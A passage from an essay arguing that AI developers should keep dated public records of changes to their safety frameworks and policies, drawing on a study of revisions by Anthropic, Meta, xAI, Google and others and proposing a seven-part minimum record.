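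Changelog entries are more useful when they show the direction of a change. Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months on how to improve its framework, and now promises one at least every twelve months. Its changelog entry mentions "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which doesn't show whether the discussions became more or less frequent. Meta weakened a much more important rule, but wrote that its measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so readers can understand the change without opening either version.

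Zhu's percentages should be read with some caution because Zhu designed the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, language models did much of the coding, and no second person coded independently. Zhu's re-examination of the disputes lowered the share of changes that developers had not mentioned at all from 53% to 30%. The share they had not fully announced is safer to rely on because it fell only from 67% to 64%.

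METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes a changelog section that developers could copy. In it, an imaginary developer promises to give every update a version number, a date and a changelog describing why and how the framework changed. METR drew this section mainly from the EU code, and states that the document does not represent its recommendations "absent regulatory requirements". The section is therefore more an example of how to comply than an argument for better records.

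METR follows the practice itself. Its August 2025 version had no changelog, but in November METR added one that went back to the first version in April and linked to line-by-line comparisons. Some entries are admirably blunt, such as "Removed red-teaming" and "Reduced public transparency requirements". Others, such as "Updated document retention periods", have the same fault as Microsoft's.

Evaluations of safety frameworks have mostly focused on the current text. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung suggest judging transparency by whether commitments are clear and complete and come with reasons, but these are reasons for the current policy, not for its revisions. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers against 65 criteria. According to Zhu, they observed that outsiders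 can't tell adaptation from weakening without changelogs, but they compared successive versions for only two developers.

Other critics want developers to restore or strengthen the promises themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, recommends that Anthropic reverse its retreat on pausing. Gallagher, writing for The Midas Project, argues that current law sets weak minimum standards, requires no independent verification, and does not stop developers from weakening a commitment when it becomes inconvenient. She would prefer that outside experts write the standards, as an independent board does for American company accounts. The Midas Project's tracker relies on policy changes being visible, but Gallagher's article does not ask developers to keep changelogs.

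In the discussion of Greenblatt's criticism of Anthropic's insider footnote, the participant who had defended late changes was fairly sympathetic to Greenblatt's reply. The participant suggested that voluntary policies should include rules for their own revision, perhaps with a public comment period before a change takes effect, and thought even a short period could add some value. The participant made this suggestion in passing and didn't specify a length or procedure, but it goes further than Zhu's duty because it would let readers respond before the change applied.

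### Proposals about other policies

The closest precedent for a general rule comes from outside AI. Ranking Digital Rights' *F2. Changes to terms of service* is part of a scorecard that rates internet and telecoms companies on how they treat users' rights. It covers whether, how and how far in advance a company notifies users of changes, and whether the company keeps "a public archive or change log". Ranking Digital Rights applies much the same test to privacy policies. It also promises to give at least two weeks' notice of changes to its own privacy policy and to archive past versions.

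WikiRate, a site that publishes data on companies, defines a public archive for this purpose as one that contains previous versions or comprehensively explains each round of changes. The test is too easy because a company could pass by explaining its changes while deleting every old text, and readers would have to trust its explanations.

Open Terms Archive's *Study* (2026) is an early attempt to classify how large internet platforms disclose policy changes. It starts from the complaint that platforms often give users minimal, last-minute or no direct notice.

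In AI, the nearest equivalent applies to models, not policies. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), an academic scorecard, gave a developer one point if its model was guaranteed not to change under a fixed version number, and another for a log describing each change to the model. Both indicators remain in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which covers 13 developers. The 2025 edition also has indicators on usage policies and rules for model behaviour, including which uses a developer prohibits and how it enforces the rules, but none on changes to those policies. Applying the two model indicators to policy texts could fill this gap.

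No organisation appears to have formally proposed that every safety-relevant policy keep a dated public history. This broad requirement combines Zhu's duty with a test that Ranking Digital Rights designed for other companies, so its supporters have to justify it for each kind of document.

### The argument from reliance

Outsiders base decisions and judgements on these texts. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the Future of Life Institute's grades depend largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures. The institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development near danger thresholds. Reviewers can reach that conclusion only if they know what the earlier commitments were.

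A dated history is useful even to a sceptic who thinks nobody should rely on a voluntary policy. The participant who suggested a comment period held a moderate form of this view, that such policies offer less assurance than people suppose and are useful mainly for showing how a company is thinking at a given moment. Without a date, nobody knows which moment the policy describes. People rely least on general pages, which few consult before making a decision. Some of these pages contain firm promises, though, and a developer that doesn't want to keep a history of its general pages can put its promises somewhere else.

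Relying on a policy also requires a text that stays the same. If a reviewer grades a framework in January and the developer revises it in March, the grade may apply to a promise the developer no longer makes. Zhu therefore advises reviewers to state which version they scored and to score again after each revision. They can do this only if each version has a label that the developer never reuses.

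Outsiders can often track changes to a policy's text themselves, so the claim that only the developer can supply a complete and timely record is only partly true. xAI published no account of any of the four framework revisions that Zhu examined, but Zhu could still compare the versions. The comparison shows, for example, that in June 2026 xAI replaced its numerical limit on how often a model may lie in the MASK test with a general standard for acceptable risk, but it can't show why xAI made the change.

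Outsiders sometimes can't get the text of a policy version. Zhu could not retrieve three framework versions known to exist. Anthropic's compliance framework has a detailed changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions from the portal that hosts it, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

Zhu's count shows that developers' own accounts leave out a great deal. The stronger conclusion is that developers have to supply the reasons, the dates and any advance notice, while both developers and outsiders should keep the policy texts.

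The last premise is that the burden on developers is small. The eight revisions contained an average of 49 material changes. At ten minutes per change, listing them would take about eight hours for an average revision, thirteen and a half hours for Meta's 81 changes, and less than an hour for the five in version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy. Ten minutes is a guess, but even at half an hour per change, the work would be trivial compared with testing a frontier model. The main burden on a developer is the criticism that an accurate list invites.

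### Objections and replies

The most serious objection to the proposal is that developers may promise less if a permanent public record shows every promise they weaken. That record would add to the bad incentives that Anthropic blamed on its old binding commitments, and cautious lawyers would respond by replacing "we will" with "we aim to".

Part of the reply is that a promise the developer can drop unnoticed isn't worth much. Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced weakened, removed or relocated them, so developers are already retreating under the present system. A common rule would also remove a disadvantage for Anthropic, which publishes redlines while xAI gives critics no list of changes to work from. Some developers would probably still write vaguer policies, and nobody has measured how many.

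Listing too few changes separately has been a bigger problem in the published accounts than filling them with trivial edits, which is another worry about the proposal. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, by Zhu's count, but had only three separate items for 86 material changes. A list with 30 words for each change would take 2,580 words, less than a fifth of the length. Putting the weakened commitments first would help readers who stop early. Typing corrections can share one line, and a redline lets anyone check that they are only typing corrections.

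Publishing old versions could also expose a company to lawsuits or confuse its users. A line at the top of each old version, giving the date it lapsed and a link to the current one, would easily prevent confusion. The legal concern is stronger, because a dated archive makes it easier to show that a company broke the rule in force at the time. But the company may need the same archive to show that it complied. Customers, journalists and the Internet Archive may have copies anyway, in which case deleting the official one mostly removes access for people who didn't save their own.

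Developers have to withhold some security details, because a list of defences against theft could help a thief. The hypothetical developer in METR's example describes the character of each redaction, gives a reason for it, keeps the full text for five years and shows it to an independent expert, who comments on whether the redaction is appropriate. The same method would work for a changelog. If a developer loosened a rule in a redacted passage, the entry could read "We reduced one access control in section 3; an outside reviewer has seen both versions." Readers would learn the direction of the change but nothing useful for an attack. They would still have to trust a reviewer whom the developer probably chose.

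The last objection is that developers need to revise their policies quickly. Keeping a record hardly slows them down (Anthropic logged five versions in under five months), but a comment period would. If Anthropic had promised 14 days' notice before weakening a rule, the insider footnote it published on 14 May 2025 would have taken effect on 28 May, six days after it released Claude Opus 4. Greenblatt's criticism of 23 May would have come five days before the change took effect. But Anthropic would have had to postpone the release, meet the old security standard or break its promise.

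Whether that delay is good depends on why a company wants the change. If the old rule is mistaken, the delay is wasteful, and in an emergency it could be harmful. If the company can't meet the rule in time, the delay does what critics want. A reasonable compromise would let developers strengthen rules at once but require notice before they weaken one, with an exception for emergencies that the developer explains in writing. Requiring notice goes beyond keeping a dated history, and a developer could accept the history without it.

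Gallagher's article points to another limitation, which is that even a perfect history of weak rules would not make the rules stronger. That is a good reason to ask for better standards as well. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, argues that AI changes too quickly for policymakers to write good technical standards. His argument doesn't count against requiring developers to keep records, because they would still decide the content of their policies. People who disagree about what companies should promise could still agree that companies should keep their old promises visible.

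### A minimum record

The record needs seven parts to answer the five questions about a revision. AI developers or outside groups already supply each part for at least one policy.

| Part | Question it answers | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| A label that the developer never reuses | Which text is this? (needed for all five) | Anthropic's version 2.2, for a change to one footnote |
| A publication date and an effective date | When? | OpenAI's October 2026 usage-policy revision |
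| A redline against the previous version | What changed? | Anthropic's version 3.1 |
| A reason for each material change, with its direction | What changed, and why? | Anthropic's July 2026 entry on who may read its full Risk Reports |
| A stable address for each full text | What did the text say before? | OpenAI's dated Model Spec pages |
| A copy held by an outside party | What did the text say before, if the developer deletes it? | Open Terms Archive's collection |
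| A notice to anyone who signs up | How would a reader have learned of it? | OpenAI's form for usage-policy updates |

The two dates need clear labels. In one copy of METR's example framework, the opening page gives the last update as 18 November 2025, while the changelog dates the same version 26 November. The gap is harmless in an example, but in a real policy it could determine which rule applied to a model released on 20 November.

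The list of reasons highlights the important edits in the redline, but its writer can forget or leave out some of them. Zhu suggests that changelog writers tend to record the changes they meant to make and overlook others. The writer should therefore go through the redline line by line rather than rely on memory.

The outside copy should be automatic, so it doesn't depend on somebody noticing a revision. A developer could send each new version to an archive on the day of publication and publish the file's hash, so anyone could confirm the two copies match. This would cost almost nothing and also protect the developer against forged versions.

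A general page that changes every few years could have a very short record. A usage policy or safety framework would need more entries, but its record would have the same parts.

### The record applied to Google's AI Principles

When Google overwrote its AI Principles page in February 2025, it announced three new tenets without mentioning the pledges it had dropped. If it had kept a dated public history of the page, a visitor that day could still have found those pledges on Google's site.

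| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | "AI Principles, 4 February 2025", on both the web page and the PDF |
| Dates | Published on 4 February 2025; effective date for Google to state |
| Redline | The old list of applications that Google would not pursue, marked as deleted |
| Material changes | Removed: pledges not to build weapons or surveillance that violates international norms. Weakened: the ban on technologies that contravene international law, now an aim. Removed: promises on explanations, appeal, notice and consent |
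| Reasons | For Google to state, change by change |
| Stable address | Separate pages for the old and new texts |
| Outside copy | The old text, in the Internet Archive since at least 30 January |
| Notice | An e-mail to subscribers containing the list of changes |

The label would be a date because outsiders don't know how many versions came before this one. Putting the same label on the web page and the PDF would also have shown that they were meant to be the same text, so any difference would have been an obvious mistake.

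The redline would have been messy because Google replaced almost the whole page, so the short list of material changes would have been more useful here. Journalists could have quoted the list instead of comparing screenshots, and readers would also have learned that Google had dropped its promises on explanations and appeal.

Google could still have dropped every pledge and given the same general reasons as in its blog post, but it would have had to put them beside the words "pledge not to build weapons: removed". Fifteen days after Google removed the limits, three senators published a letter asking why. The record would have either contained the answer or shown that Google had not given one.
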